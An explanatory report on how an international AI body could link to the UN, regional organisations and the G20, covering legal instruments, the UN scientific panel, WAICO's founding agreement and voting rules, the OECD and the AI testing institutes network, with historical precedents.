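# Formal liaison arrangements between an international AI body and the United Nations, regional organisations and the G20

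## What liaison arrangements are and whom they connect

A liaison arrangement is any standing, agreed channel through which two bodies inform each other, consult each other or send representatives to each other's meetings. The United Nations (UN) has had such channels with other organisations since the 1940s. They range from treaties that two assemblies had to approve to annual invitations repeated mostly out of custom.

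An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would need several liaison arrangements. It might monitor the most capable AI systems, evaluate them for dangerous abilities or write safety standards, but it would have little power to act on what it found. If its evaluators concluded that a new model could help a small group attack power grids in several countries, they could not impose sanctions, change European law or make the leaders of the largest economies discuss the threat. Other bodies can do those things, but the AI body would not control them. It would also need to hear from those bodies, because a regional regulator may learn of an accident first and a UN resolution may give the AI body a task for which it has no staff.

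### International organisations and the organs of the UN

An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, with its own organs and legal personality, which lets it hold rights and sign agreements in its own name. States signed the founding agreement of one such organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, is part of the UN. In most international organisations, the governing bodies are an assembly of member states and often a smaller board that takes decisions between the assembly's sessions. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a secretary-general or director general.

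Secretariats can talk to each other every day, but they normally need their governing bodies' authority to commit their organisations. For example, the Director-General of the World Trade Organization (WTO) signed its 1995 arrangement with the UN after the WTO's General Council had given him a mandate to do so, according to the United Nations' *Strengthening international organizations in the area of multilateral trade* (1996).

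Four parts of the UN matter most to an outside body. The United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, sets out what the three councils and assemblies among them may do:

- The General Assembly consists of all member states, with one vote each. It can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but to governments it can only make recommendations. Inside the UN it has more power: it approves the budget, creates subsidiary organs and has to approve the agreements that tie specialised agencies (independent organisations such as the World Health Organization) to the UN.
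- The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, which can include economic sanctions and the cutting of communications. A decision takes nine votes, and on anything other than procedure a permanent member can block it.
- The Economic and Social Council has 54 members, whom the Assembly elects for three years. It negotiates the agreements with specialised agencies, can arrange to receive regular reports from them and can let them take part in its meetings without a vote.
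- The Secretary-General heads the UN's own secretariat and is the usual address for letters from outside. Under the agreement that the United Nations (1957) made with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, the agency sends its proposals for agenda items to the Secretary-General, who brings them to the right organ.

The UN Charter gives rights to be heard only to states. The Security Council must invite a state that is party to a dispute under discussion, and the Economic and Social Council must invite a UN member when a matter particularly concerns it. The Economic and Social Council "may make arrangements" for specialised agencies to attend, but it does not have to. These provisions give no seat to an AI body that is not a specialised agency, so it must get one by agreement or invitation.

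### Regional organisations and the G20

A regional organisation draws its members from one region. The European Union (EU), the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) all have founding treaties, organs and permanent staff, so an AI body can sign an agreement with them and knows whom to contact if problems arise. The United Nations Charter also sets rules for regional bodies that deal with peace and security. They may not take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, and the Council must at all times be "kept fully informed" of what they do or plan.

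The G20, by contrast, is an informal group of nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union, with no founding treaty. Its leaders have met at least once a year since 2008, when they gathered to deal with the financial crisis. Groups of this kind lack a permanent secretariat, staff and headquarters, according to *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2024), but states now use them to manage many global issues continuously rather than only in emergencies.

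The G20's informality leaves an AI body with nobody who can sign an agreement on the group's behalf. The UN can conclude a treaty because it is a legal person with organs that can commit it. The G20 is not a legal entity, and its presidency changes every year, from South Africa in 2025 to the United States in 2026 and the United Kingdom in 2027. A letter of support from the presidency would commit only one government for one year. Still, an AI body could hardly ignore the group, whose members account for 85 per cent of world output and two-thirds of the world's population, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Two of those members, the EU and the African Union, are organisations with which it could have a firm agreement.

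### What a liaison arrangement does

Liaison arrangements let organisations share information, express their views and divide work. Two organisations concerned with trade and patents provide brief examples.

Liaison arrangements are most commonly used to exchange information. The WTO requires its members to notify it of their intellectual property laws, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a specialised agency in Geneva, keeps a collection of the same laws. Under the *Agreement Between the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization* (1995), the WTO's secretariat gives WIPO a free copy of every such law it receives for its collection. A government that has already given a law to WIPO can tell the WTO so, and the WTO's secretariat then gets its copy from WIPO. An AI body could use almost the same clause for national AI laws. Incident reports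 would be harder to share, since many of them would be confidential, and the staff of WIPO and the WTO undertake to exchange only non-confidential information in their joint work on technical assistance.

Observer status lets an organisation attend meetings where others make the decisions, but the access it gives can be narrow. Under rules that the WTO's General Council adopted in July 1996, for example, an organisation must have a direct interest in trade policy and apply to each WTO body separately. The budget committee and the dispute settlement body do not consider applications, though the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have special terms in dispute settlement. Observers receive the main documents and may be invited to speak, normally after the members.

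Dividing work is the most demanding form of liaison for both sides. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the older Paris Convention, which WIPO administers, both protect flags and other state emblems against use as trademarks. Under a 1995 agreement between the two organisations, WIPO circulates the emblems and collects objections for both, with a single twelve-month deadline. The WTO has no machinery of its own for this, so it would be in some difficulty if WIPO stopped. A month's delay in receiving information is a nuisance, but when one body relies on another to perform a task, the task goes undone if the other stops. An AI body should therefore probably want a firmer instrument for sharing out evaluations or inspections than for exchanging documents.

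### Six instruments, from firm to loose

Firmness is how hard it is for one side to end the link alone. A firm instrument is not necessarily useful, and its duties can be rather soft.

A clause in an organisation's founding treaty is the firmest form of liaison arrangement. It binds the member states and the organs they created. The Statute of the IAEA, for example, authorises the agency to make an agreement with the UN, and requires that agreement to provide for reports to the UN and for the agency to consider UN resolutions. Neither a director general nor a board can drop such a clause. The member states would have to amend the treaty through its own procedure, and a government that dislikes the link can leave the organisation without ending the link for the other members. However, the IAEA's Statute could not bind the UN, so the agency needed a second instrument, the agreement itself.

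The second instrument is the relationship agreement, a binding treaty between the UN and another organisation. For a specialised agency, the Economic and Social Council negotiates it and the General Assembly approves it. The practice goes back to the UN's first months. *Article 63*, an official UN record of how its organs have applied that article of the Charter, describes how a committee of the Council went through a list of standard subjects for these agreements. The list included some subjects that were not in the Charter, such as "liaison", and the committee agreed that agencies with headquarters away from the UN should appoint liaison officers. The Council's president also rejected the idea that the UN and its agencies must have identical memberships, which would help an AI body that some UN members may decline to join.

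Such an agreement may impose only modest duties. The UN's agreement with WIPO requires the agency to put the UN's formal recommendations before its own governing organ, consult the UN about them on request and report the outcome. It does not have to follow them. An agreement can still be hard to leave. The one between the UN and the IAEA has no termination clause, and it can be changed only if both the General Assembly and the agency's General Conference approve. Under the general law of treaties, a party to a treaty with no termination clause normally cannot withdraw on its own, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Parties can include an exit clause, as WIPO and the WTO did in their own agreement, which is also a binding treaty. Either can end it by written notice, and it lapses one year after the other side receives the notice, unless the notice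 names a longer period or both agree on another. A year would give the WTO some time to set up its own handling of emblems.

An exchange of letters is a lighter arrangement, in which the heads of two organisations sign matching texts without a long negotiation between assemblies. The UN and the WTO did this on 29 September 1995, less than six months after the General Council's mandate. They could act quickly because they continued the UN's practice with the WTO's predecessor, as described in a 1976 UN document. The letters cover exchange of information, representation at each other's meetings and cooperation between the secretariats. The United Nations report on them describes a "flexible framework" that can be reviewed as needs change, and either side can ask for a review at any time. The Economic and Social Council did not have to approve the letters and only took note "with satisfaction"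 in *Arrangements governing the framework for cooperation* (1995). Yet the UN published them in its Treaty Series, the official collection of treaties and international agreements, as *Exchange of letters constituting a global arrangement on cooperation* (2001). They therefore probably count as a legal agreement with light duties, and ending it would take little more than another letter.

This arrangement led the heads of the WTO and the UN Conference on Trade and Development to agree, by January 1996, to meet every six months. They met again in June, and their staffs wrote a first joint study between the two meetings.

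A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement that is usually not legally binding. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports the provisional view of a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that this depends on whether the participants intended to be legally bound, and that the document's title does not settle the question. It gives the example of a case between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding as a binding treaty. A sentence declaring that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient", but other provisions can contradict it, and the committee discussed the difficult case of a document that contains both such a sentence and a clause on settling disputes. The Commission's work covers memoranda between organisations as well as between states,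 so an AI body that wants a loose arrangement should include the sentence and omit the dispute clause. Either side can then stop carrying out the arrangement without breaking international law. The consequences of stopping are political, and when a small new body deals with a large government, they may fall mostly on the small body.

A standing invitation is one body's decision to let another attend its meetings until further notice, without a jointly signed agreement. The decision binds the host only through the host's own rules, so a host without rules can cancel at will. Observer status at the WTO is a strong version because published rules govern it, but an observer still loses the status if it attends no meetings for a year, or for two years in the case of the Ministerial Conference.

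The loosest liaison arrangements rest only on habit, and they can look much firmer than they are. GIS Reports' *What role should the G20 play?* describes "standing invitations" to the UN, the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, had attended every G20 leaders' summit since she took office in 2019. For the summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, the United States invited no head of any international organisation. According to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026), a White House official said that only leaders of sovereign nations had been invited, and that the organisations "are not G20 members". A year earlier, South Africa had invited the UN Secretary-General, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) and the heads of several other bodies. No rule required the United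 States to do the same, and the G20 had no secretariat to which the organisations could complain.

Contact continued at a lower level when Georgieva and the president of the World Bank, Ajay Banga, attended the G20 finance ministers' meeting in North Carolina earlier in 2026. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* reported that Britain has privately indicated that it will invite both to its summit in Manchester in November 2027. A new presidency can therefore restore a practice that the previous one dropped. But an AI body that had planned to warn leaders in Miami would have had to wait a year or find a government to speak for it. South Africa, a full member of the G20, could not have done this at the summit because the United States had not invited it either.

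## The AI bodies that exist and their links to the United Nations

Since 2020, governments have been creating international AI bodies, whose links to the UN vary widely. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are parts of the UN, so they need no agreement with it. WAICO is a separate organisation whose founding treaty mentions the UN. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI partnership and has long attended the General Assembly as an observer. The network of government institutes that test advanced AI models has no UN link of its own.

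### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, the General Assembly promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to its Pact for the Future. Governments took another eleven months to agree on how the two should work, and the Assembly adopted the terms without a vote in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Pan (2025) reported in *UN General Assembly adopts resolution creating new mechanisms for global AI governance* that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, insisted that these countries take a full part in shaping AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, expected the new bodies to help developing countries in particular to build up their abilities.

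The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members after a public call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. Governments can therefore vote on the list but cannot send or instruct delegates.

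States had agreed on the panel's rules, but not all of them supported the first list of members. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation argued that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. The vote does not keep American scientists off the panel, but it may well limit what the panel can learn, because American companies hold much of the evidence on the most capable systems and a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige them or their government to share it.

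The panel's main task is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel presents it to the Global Dialogue, and its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel has no direct channel to the Security Council. If its members came to believe between reports that a new model was dangerous, they could tell the Assembly at the next briefing, but a government or the Secretary-General would have to raise the matter with the Council.

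Military systems are outside the panel's remit. The Global Digital Compact covers only the non-military domain, and the June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), had the same limit. This complicates raising an alarm, because the same model can often write code for both a bank and an army. The panel's reliance on existing research could also cause trouble, because an outside body that tests models under confidentiality agreements could not easily contribute its results to the panel's report. It would probably have to publish them first or give the panel a version without the sensitive details.

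The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, which companies, researchers and civil society groups can also attend. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's specialised agency for telecommunications. It will next meet in New York in 2027. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Secretary-General's spokesperson announced that the panel would submit its annual reports to both sessions.

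Under the resolution, each session produces a co-chairs' summary rather than a text that governments negotiate line by line. Around the 2027 session, the co-chairs are also to consult governments on "common understandings", which will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these initiatives cannot lead to binding rules on AI and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. This is a fair description of the mandates, but bodies with weak mandates can still affect the law. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also only assesses research, and its first report in 1990 helped governments prepare the climate convention they signed in 1992.

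WAICO or any other outside organisation could not sign an agreement with the panel or the Dialogue, because neither has legal personality. It would have to deal with the UN as a whole, which coordinates its agencies' AI work through a separate inter-agency working group. The Assembly can also change or abolish either body with another resolution, so a treaty clause naming the panel as an outside organisation's partner could become obsolete within a few years.

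### What the WAICO agreement provides for outsiders

China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan had posted the document on a government website for public comment until 15 July, according to Zakon.kz's *Kazakhstan becomes a founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Russia's foreign ministry later published the agreement.

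Magliveras summarises the four purposes in Article 2 as developing AI that puts people first, building an open and non-discriminatory environment for it, narrowing the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not, and dealing with its risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, much like the UN's resolution, and lists its functions. Most of them concern the members themselves, such as matching those that need AI services with those that can supply them, training people, encouraging open-source work, and aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The last two are to promote global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework", and to cooperate with other international organisations.

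The word "convergence" does not specify a direction. Without breaching Article 3, WAICO's members could adjust their own rules to what the UN's panel and Dialogue recommend, or they could agree on a position in Shanghai and then try to persuade the UN to adopt it. Article 3 is much looser than the UN clause in the IAEA's Statute because it makes the UN link only one function among several, imposes no duty to report and names no UN organ for WAICO to turn to.

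Magliveras suggests that the link could still become important if WAICO produced binding rules on AI. He asks whether the UN could then leave WAICO, as an organisation, out of the Global Dialogue's deliberations, and whether the scientific panel could avoid building on WAICO's work if governments asked the panel to draft a legal instrument. Binding rules and such a request both look remote at the moment. The panel assesses research and does not draft law, and Russia's digital ministry has described the WAICO agreement as a framework for voluntary cooperation under each country's own laws. In Kommersant's *Neural networks signed up for global development*, officials said that members have no duty to use particular models, that the agreement does not regulate technology transfer, and that joint projects will need separate arrangements. The ministry does expect common approaches to evaluating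 how well AI systems work and how safe they are, which is probably the part of most interest to an evaluation body.

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no conditions for applicants, so a country does not need an AI industry or an AI law to join. The Council, which consists of the member states and takes WAICO's decisions, approves applications. The agreement's only other organ is the secretariat.

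Article 9 also allows WAICO to take money from companies, individuals, international organisations and governments as well as from its members, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may earn revenue from cooperative projects too, which Magliveras reads as permission to sell services, possibly even to other international organisations. Because WAICO is supposed to help evaluate AI systems, it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest if it accepted money from the companies that build them. The Council still has to write the organisation's financial regulations.

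### How the Council would vote

The Council's plenary session can act only when two-thirds of the member states are present. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can make a decision.

With 38 members, a two-thirds quorum is 26 states. If all 26 vote, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority of 18. Magliveras says 13 votes were enough with the original 29 members, but the quorum was then 20 states and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the correct figure is 14. The table assumes that every state present votes for or against.

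| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed with a bare quorum | Votes needed with all present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Eighteen is fewer than half of the 38 members, and abstentions can lower the number further because international bodies normally do not count an abstaining state as "voting". If 26 states attended and eight abstained, twelve votes would be enough, which is less than a third of the membership. If the Council decides on outside links the way it decides everything else, that minority could approve an agreement with the UN or accept a large gift from a company.

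The figure of 38 is still hypothetical, because only states that have ratified the agreement will be members, and Article 15 lets it enter into force after three ratifications. With three members, two would be a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single state could then take decisions, but this is true only if the other state present abstains, because a proposal with half the votes fails. His broader worry still holds, since two states could adopt the rules of procedure and financial regulations for an organisation that dozens of others had signed up to found. Later members could change these rules only by the two-thirds majority or by consensus.

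### From 29 signatures to entry into force

The membership has grown mainly in Asia and Africa. The original signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of ASEAN. According to CCTV News's *More countries sign the agreement establishing WAICO* (2026), eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That brought the total to 37 signatories, and by November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

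The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) approved the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of the 38 to do so and the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Later that month, Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, as Vesti.Ru reported in *Agreement on creating a world organisation for AI cooperation accepted*. As depositary, China receives each state's formal notice and keeps the official record of who has joined.

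It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Russia becomes a co-founder of the World Organization for Cooperation in AI* gives 26 November 2026 as the date it takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have mixed up the two. Article 15 requires three ratifications, and the Chinese and Russian approvals account for only two. If the November date is right, a third state must have completed its procedure with much less publicity, which is quite possible if its government can accept a treaty without a vote in parliament.

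The day after the signing, China's planning commission and foreign ministry called the signatories together in Shanghai to discuss AI governance and industrial cooperation, as Zhang (2026) reported in *WAICO promotion meeting held successfully*. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first WAICO summit in Beijing, at which Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics. One of them also condemned the military use of AI by the United States and Israel, although the organisation's remit is civilian. If the agreement was not yet in force, the summit was legally a meeting of signatories and could not take decisions as the Council.

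### No formal tie to the UN so far

WAICO appears to have neither a relationship agreement with the UN nor observer status at the General Assembly, and the Chinese and Russian governments have not announced that it is seeking either. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), called WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Any organisation can declare this, and doing so does not give it a seat or a right to speak at the UN, or oblige any UN official to respond to it.

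The absence of a formal tie proves little at this stage, because an organisation needs a functioning Council and a secretary-general before it can negotiate on its own behalf. Observer status would be the easier of the two to get. Since 1994 the General Assembly has limited it to states and to intergovernmental organisations whose work is of interest to the Assembly, and WAICO would plainly qualify once its agreement is in force. A member state would ask the Assembly to put the request on its agenda, the Assembly's legal committee would consider it, and the Assembly would decide. The Assembly usually approves such requests by consensus, but a government that regarded WAICO as a Chinese project could object and force a delay or a vote.

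For now the link consists of personal contact. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony and spoke at the conference that opened the next day. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have no obligation to continue the relationship.

### Supplement or rival

Chinese officials present WAICO as a supplement to the UN for countries that other AI bodies have neglected. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that rules lag far behind the technology, governance is fragmented and developing countries are seriously under-represented. President Xi Jinping called the organisation a response to the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed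 in 2023, and as demanding a seat at the table for every nation.

Guterres's remark is weaker support than it may seem. He tied WAICO to a Chinese initiative, not to the UN's own panel and Dialogue, and he was a guest at China's conference, where some praise for the host was to be expected. The complaint about representation has more substance. The G7, which negotiated a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, has no members from Africa or Latin America, and the OECD has only a few from Latin America and none from Africa. However, every government already has a seat at the UN's Global Dialogue. Many of them lack trained staff, computing power and money, and WAICO could help with these. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, which is a small number for dozens of countries, but the UN's panel and Dialogue offer no such programme.

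Others see the organisation as a rival forum controlled by one state. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), a summary of a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape global technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Magliveras points out that China alone devised the project and has carried it out so far. China is also the host, the depositary and the first state to ratify, and its ministries convened the signatories. He even suggests that newcomers are trying to usurp a role that the UN has failed to fill.

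No G7 or EU country was among Waico's first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The article nevertheless warns Western readers against dismissing Waico as theatre, because it could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join shortly before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Washington is unlikely to accept, given that it voted against a UN panel with no powers, though it agreed in September to a separate AI dialogue with Beijing.

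WAICO competes with the United States for influence, and UA.News mentions Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and chip supply chains, as its competitor. There is much less evidence that WAICO competes with the UN. Its agreement contains no rules that conflict with the UN's, and the panel and the Dialogue make no binding rules that it could undercut. Trouble is more likely over technical standards, which Article 3 asks members to align and which the ITU also writes. If 38 states settled their position in Shanghai before an ITU meeting, they would arrive as a bloc. EU members do the same in many UN bodies, and few people call the EU a rival to the UN.

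For warnings about dangerous systems, WAICO's membership matters more than either label. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American, and most of the others are Chinese. WAICO could collect reports on the Chinese systems if Beijing allowed it, but it would learn about the American ones only from public sources or its members' own tests.

### The OECD and its AI partnership

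The OECD has had a firmer legal basis for outside links since its founding. Article 12 of its 1960 convention allows it to establish relations with non-member states and other organisations, and to invite them to take part in its activities on terms that its council sets. A protocol to the convention gives the European Commission the right to take part in the OECD's work. The UN General Assembly made the OECD an observer in 1998. The OECD is not a specialised agency and has no duty to report to the Economic and Social Council. WAICO could follow the same route if it wanted a recognised place at the UN without many obligations.

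The OECD's AI work has two main parts, the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Partnership on AI. Governments adopted the Recommendation in 2019 and revised it in 2024. It is not legally binding, but the G20 drew on it for its own AI principles within weeks of its adoption. Canada, France and thirteen other founders launched the partnership in 2020 as a separate group with a secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI programme and had 44 members, including countries outside the OECD such as India, Brazil, Serbia and Senegal. Before the merger, the partnership was an informal group that could not easily sign agreements. It can now use the OECD's legal personality, staff and observer seat.

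The OECD and the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy announced closer cooperation on AI in September 2024, including regular evidence-based assessments of risks and opportunities. The announcement created no treaty duties, but it could still be useful to the scientific panel because the OECD compiles a database of AI incidents. The database is drawn from news reports, so it misses accidents that companies keep quiet.

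Brazil and Serbia belong to the partnership and also signed the WAICO agreement. Their officials can carry public documents and proposals between Paris and Shanghai even if the two organisations never sign an agreement. This link is useful but fragile because it depends on a few people in two ministries noticing what the other organisation needs.

### The network of national institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to work together on this. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. The new name drops the word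 "safety" and fits the members' joint work quite well, since they mostly run tests together and compare methods.

The network has no founding treaty or legal personality, so it could not sign a relationship agreement or apply for observer status. The UN would have to approach ten governments separately, or ask the British coordinator to pass on a request that no member would be bound to answer. The EU, a regional organisation, is a full member through its AI Office, with the same standing as the states in the network, but China is not a member.

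Unlike the UN's panel and WAICO, the institutes have staff who can test a model before its release. They usually get access to models from companies, under agreements that restrict what the institutes may publish. An institute that found something alarming would normally tell the company and its own government first, and that government would then decide whether to tell the UN. Kenya is in the network and also signed the WAICO agreement, so it could pass the network's published methods to WAICO, but it could not share another institute's confidential results without permission.

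## Legal forms of attachment to the United Nations

A new AI organisation could be attached to the UN in five ways. Governments could create it as a subsidiary organ within the UN, make it a specialised agency, or make it a related organisation with its own UN agreement. It could also remain outside the UN system and exchange letters with the Secretary-General or seek observer status in the General Assembly. The choice determines who controls the organisation's money and how far the General Assembly can interfere in its work.

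### Subsidiary organ

Article 22 of the United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly to establish whatever subsidiary organs it "deems necessary" for its functions. The Assembly does this by adopting a resolution, either by vote or by consensus. Member states propose the draft, or the Assembly's president asks two ambassadors to lead talks on one. National parliaments do not have to ratify the resolution.

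This form should be the quickest, but the UN's scientific panel on AI took about seventeen months to set up, even though it has no binding powers. Governments spent eleven months negotiating its rules, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain, and the panel's members were appointed about six months later.

The Security Council can create organs of its own under Article 29, and it has sometimes done so quickly. In April 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and called for a special commission to verify that it had done so. The commission's inspectors began work that June. An AI inspectorate on this model would not need the consent of the country it inspected. But any permanent member could veto its creation, including the United States and China, which would have the most to inspect.

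### Specialised agency

Article 57 of the Charter requires the UN to establish a relationship with organisations that governments have created by agreement and that have "wide international responsibilities" in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Articles 63 and 64 allow the Economic and Social Council to negotiate the terms, subject to the General Assembly's approval, and to obtain regular reports from the organisation. The organisation's own assembly normally has to approve the terms too. If no suitable organisation exists, Article 59 requires the UN, "where appropriate", to start negotiations among states to create one.

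The World Bank and the IMF became specialised agencies in 1947 but kept the UN at a distance. The two sides first met on 15 August and had draft agreements ready by early September, which the General Assembly approved on 15 November. This took only three months, partly because the UN already had a standard text from its agreements with other agencies and because the Bank and the Fund had submitted almost identical drafts.

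The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting* (1947) records the Bank's fear that investors would doubt its independence. Its president, John McCloy, explained that the Bank raised money from private investors, who had to believe that it lent on business grounds alone. They had begun to doubt its independence after a specialised agency recommended a loan to a particular country. McCloy also disliked the word "agency", because an agent usually takes orders from a principal. The UN's negotiators thought a sentence declaring the Bank independent was unnecessary, since the Charter already left such agencies outside the UN's control. McCloy replied that buyers of the Bank's securities were not skilled in interpreting the Charter.

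The Bank also wanted the UN to stop making recommendations to it about loans. The UN's lawyers advised that the UN could not give up a Charter power, so McCloy proposed that it instead declare such recommendations unwise as a matter of policy. At a later meeting, Norway's delegate objected to another safeguard, which required the UN to consult the Bank before recommending anything, arguing that the Bank could use it to block recommendations it disliked. The committee accepted the clause anyway, according to the United Nations record.

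The World Bank's *Agreement between the United Nations and the International Bank for Reconstruction* contains the final text, which differs sharply from the agreement that WIPO accepted in 1974. The WIPO agreement is closer to the usual pattern.

| Subject | World Bank, 1947 | WIPO, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| UN attendance | Board of Governors, and meetings specially called to hear the UN's view | All of WIPO's bodies |
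| Agenda items from the UN | "Due consideration" | A place on the provisional agenda, after any necessary consultation |
| UN recommendations | Only after consultation, and as a matter of policy none on particular loans | Submission to the governing organ and a report on the outcome |
| Budget | Full autonomy for the Bank | Draft budgets to the UN for comment |
| Staff | Consultation from time to time | Common standards, as far as feasible |
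| Ending the agreement | Six months' notice | No exit clause |

The clause on attendance matters because the Board of Governors meets about once a year, while the Executive Directors, who decide on loans, sit continuously. The UN had asked for a place at the directors' meetings but did not get one.

The General Assembly later learned how little influence it had over the Bank. In December 1965 it asked all international institutions to withhold assistance from South Africa and from Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies. The Bank approved new loans to both countries in 1966, arguing that its founding treaty barred it from taking politics into account. Some governments saw this as proof of the Bank's integrity, but many newly independent ones thought it proved that the Bank lacked integrity.

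McCloy's formula would be useful to an AI evaluation body. Companies that let it test unreleased models would want to know that the General Assembly could not vote on the results, and the UN could declare it sound policy to make no recommendations on particular evaluations. The Bank's freedom over its budget would be harder to copy, because the UN conceded it on the grounds that the Bank did not depend on annual contributions from its members. An evaluator funded by governments could not make that argument, and one funded by fees from AI companies would depend on the firms it tested.

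### Related organisation

A related organisation has a treaty with the UN but is not a specialised agency. The General Assembly usually asks the Secretary-General or a committee to negotiate the treaty, and both the Assembly and the organisation's own governing body approve it. The Economic and Social Council has no formal role in the process.

The IAEA's agreement with the United Nations took ten months to negotiate and approve. The General Assembly authorised talks on 11 January 1957 (United Nations, 1957), and the negotiators agreed on nearly the whole text on 24 June. The agency's General Conference approved the agreement on 23 October and the Assembly on 14 November.

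The draft agreement between the United Nations and the IAEA called the IAEA the agency "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. The specialised agencies objected to the word "primarily" because they worked in the field too. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957) mentions the International Labour Organisation's concern that the IAEA might take over the protection of workers from radiation. Most of the governments on the UN's negotiating committee wanted to keep the word, but Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld did not. The negotiators removed it and recorded in an exchange of letters that the IAEA would have "the leading position", as the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) explains. An AI agency would probably face the same dispute with the ITU over standards and with UNESCO over ethics.

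Governments deliberately kept the IAEA out of the specialised agencies. At the same meeting, the Indian delegate recalled that the Assembly had avoided the term after a long discussion, and the Soviet delegate argued that the IAEA stood much closer to the UN than those agencies did. The IAEA's subject also fitted poorly with Article 57, which does not mention weapons or security, and the IAEA has to report some cases to the Security Council. Being outside the specialised agencies created a legal problem, because the UN's lawyers doubted that the IAEA was covered by Article 96, which lets the Assembly authorise UN organs and specialised agencies to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions. In the agreement, the UN promised to take the necessary action, and the Assembly gave the authorisation later that year.

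The International Organization for Migration (IOM) took the same form more recently. On 27 April 2016 the General Assembly of the United Nations (2016) invited the Secretary-General to conclude an agreement. It approved the text 89 days later, on 25 July, in a vote the IOM reported as unanimous. The two organisations signed the agreement on 19 September at a UN meeting on refugees and migrants, which had served as a deadline.

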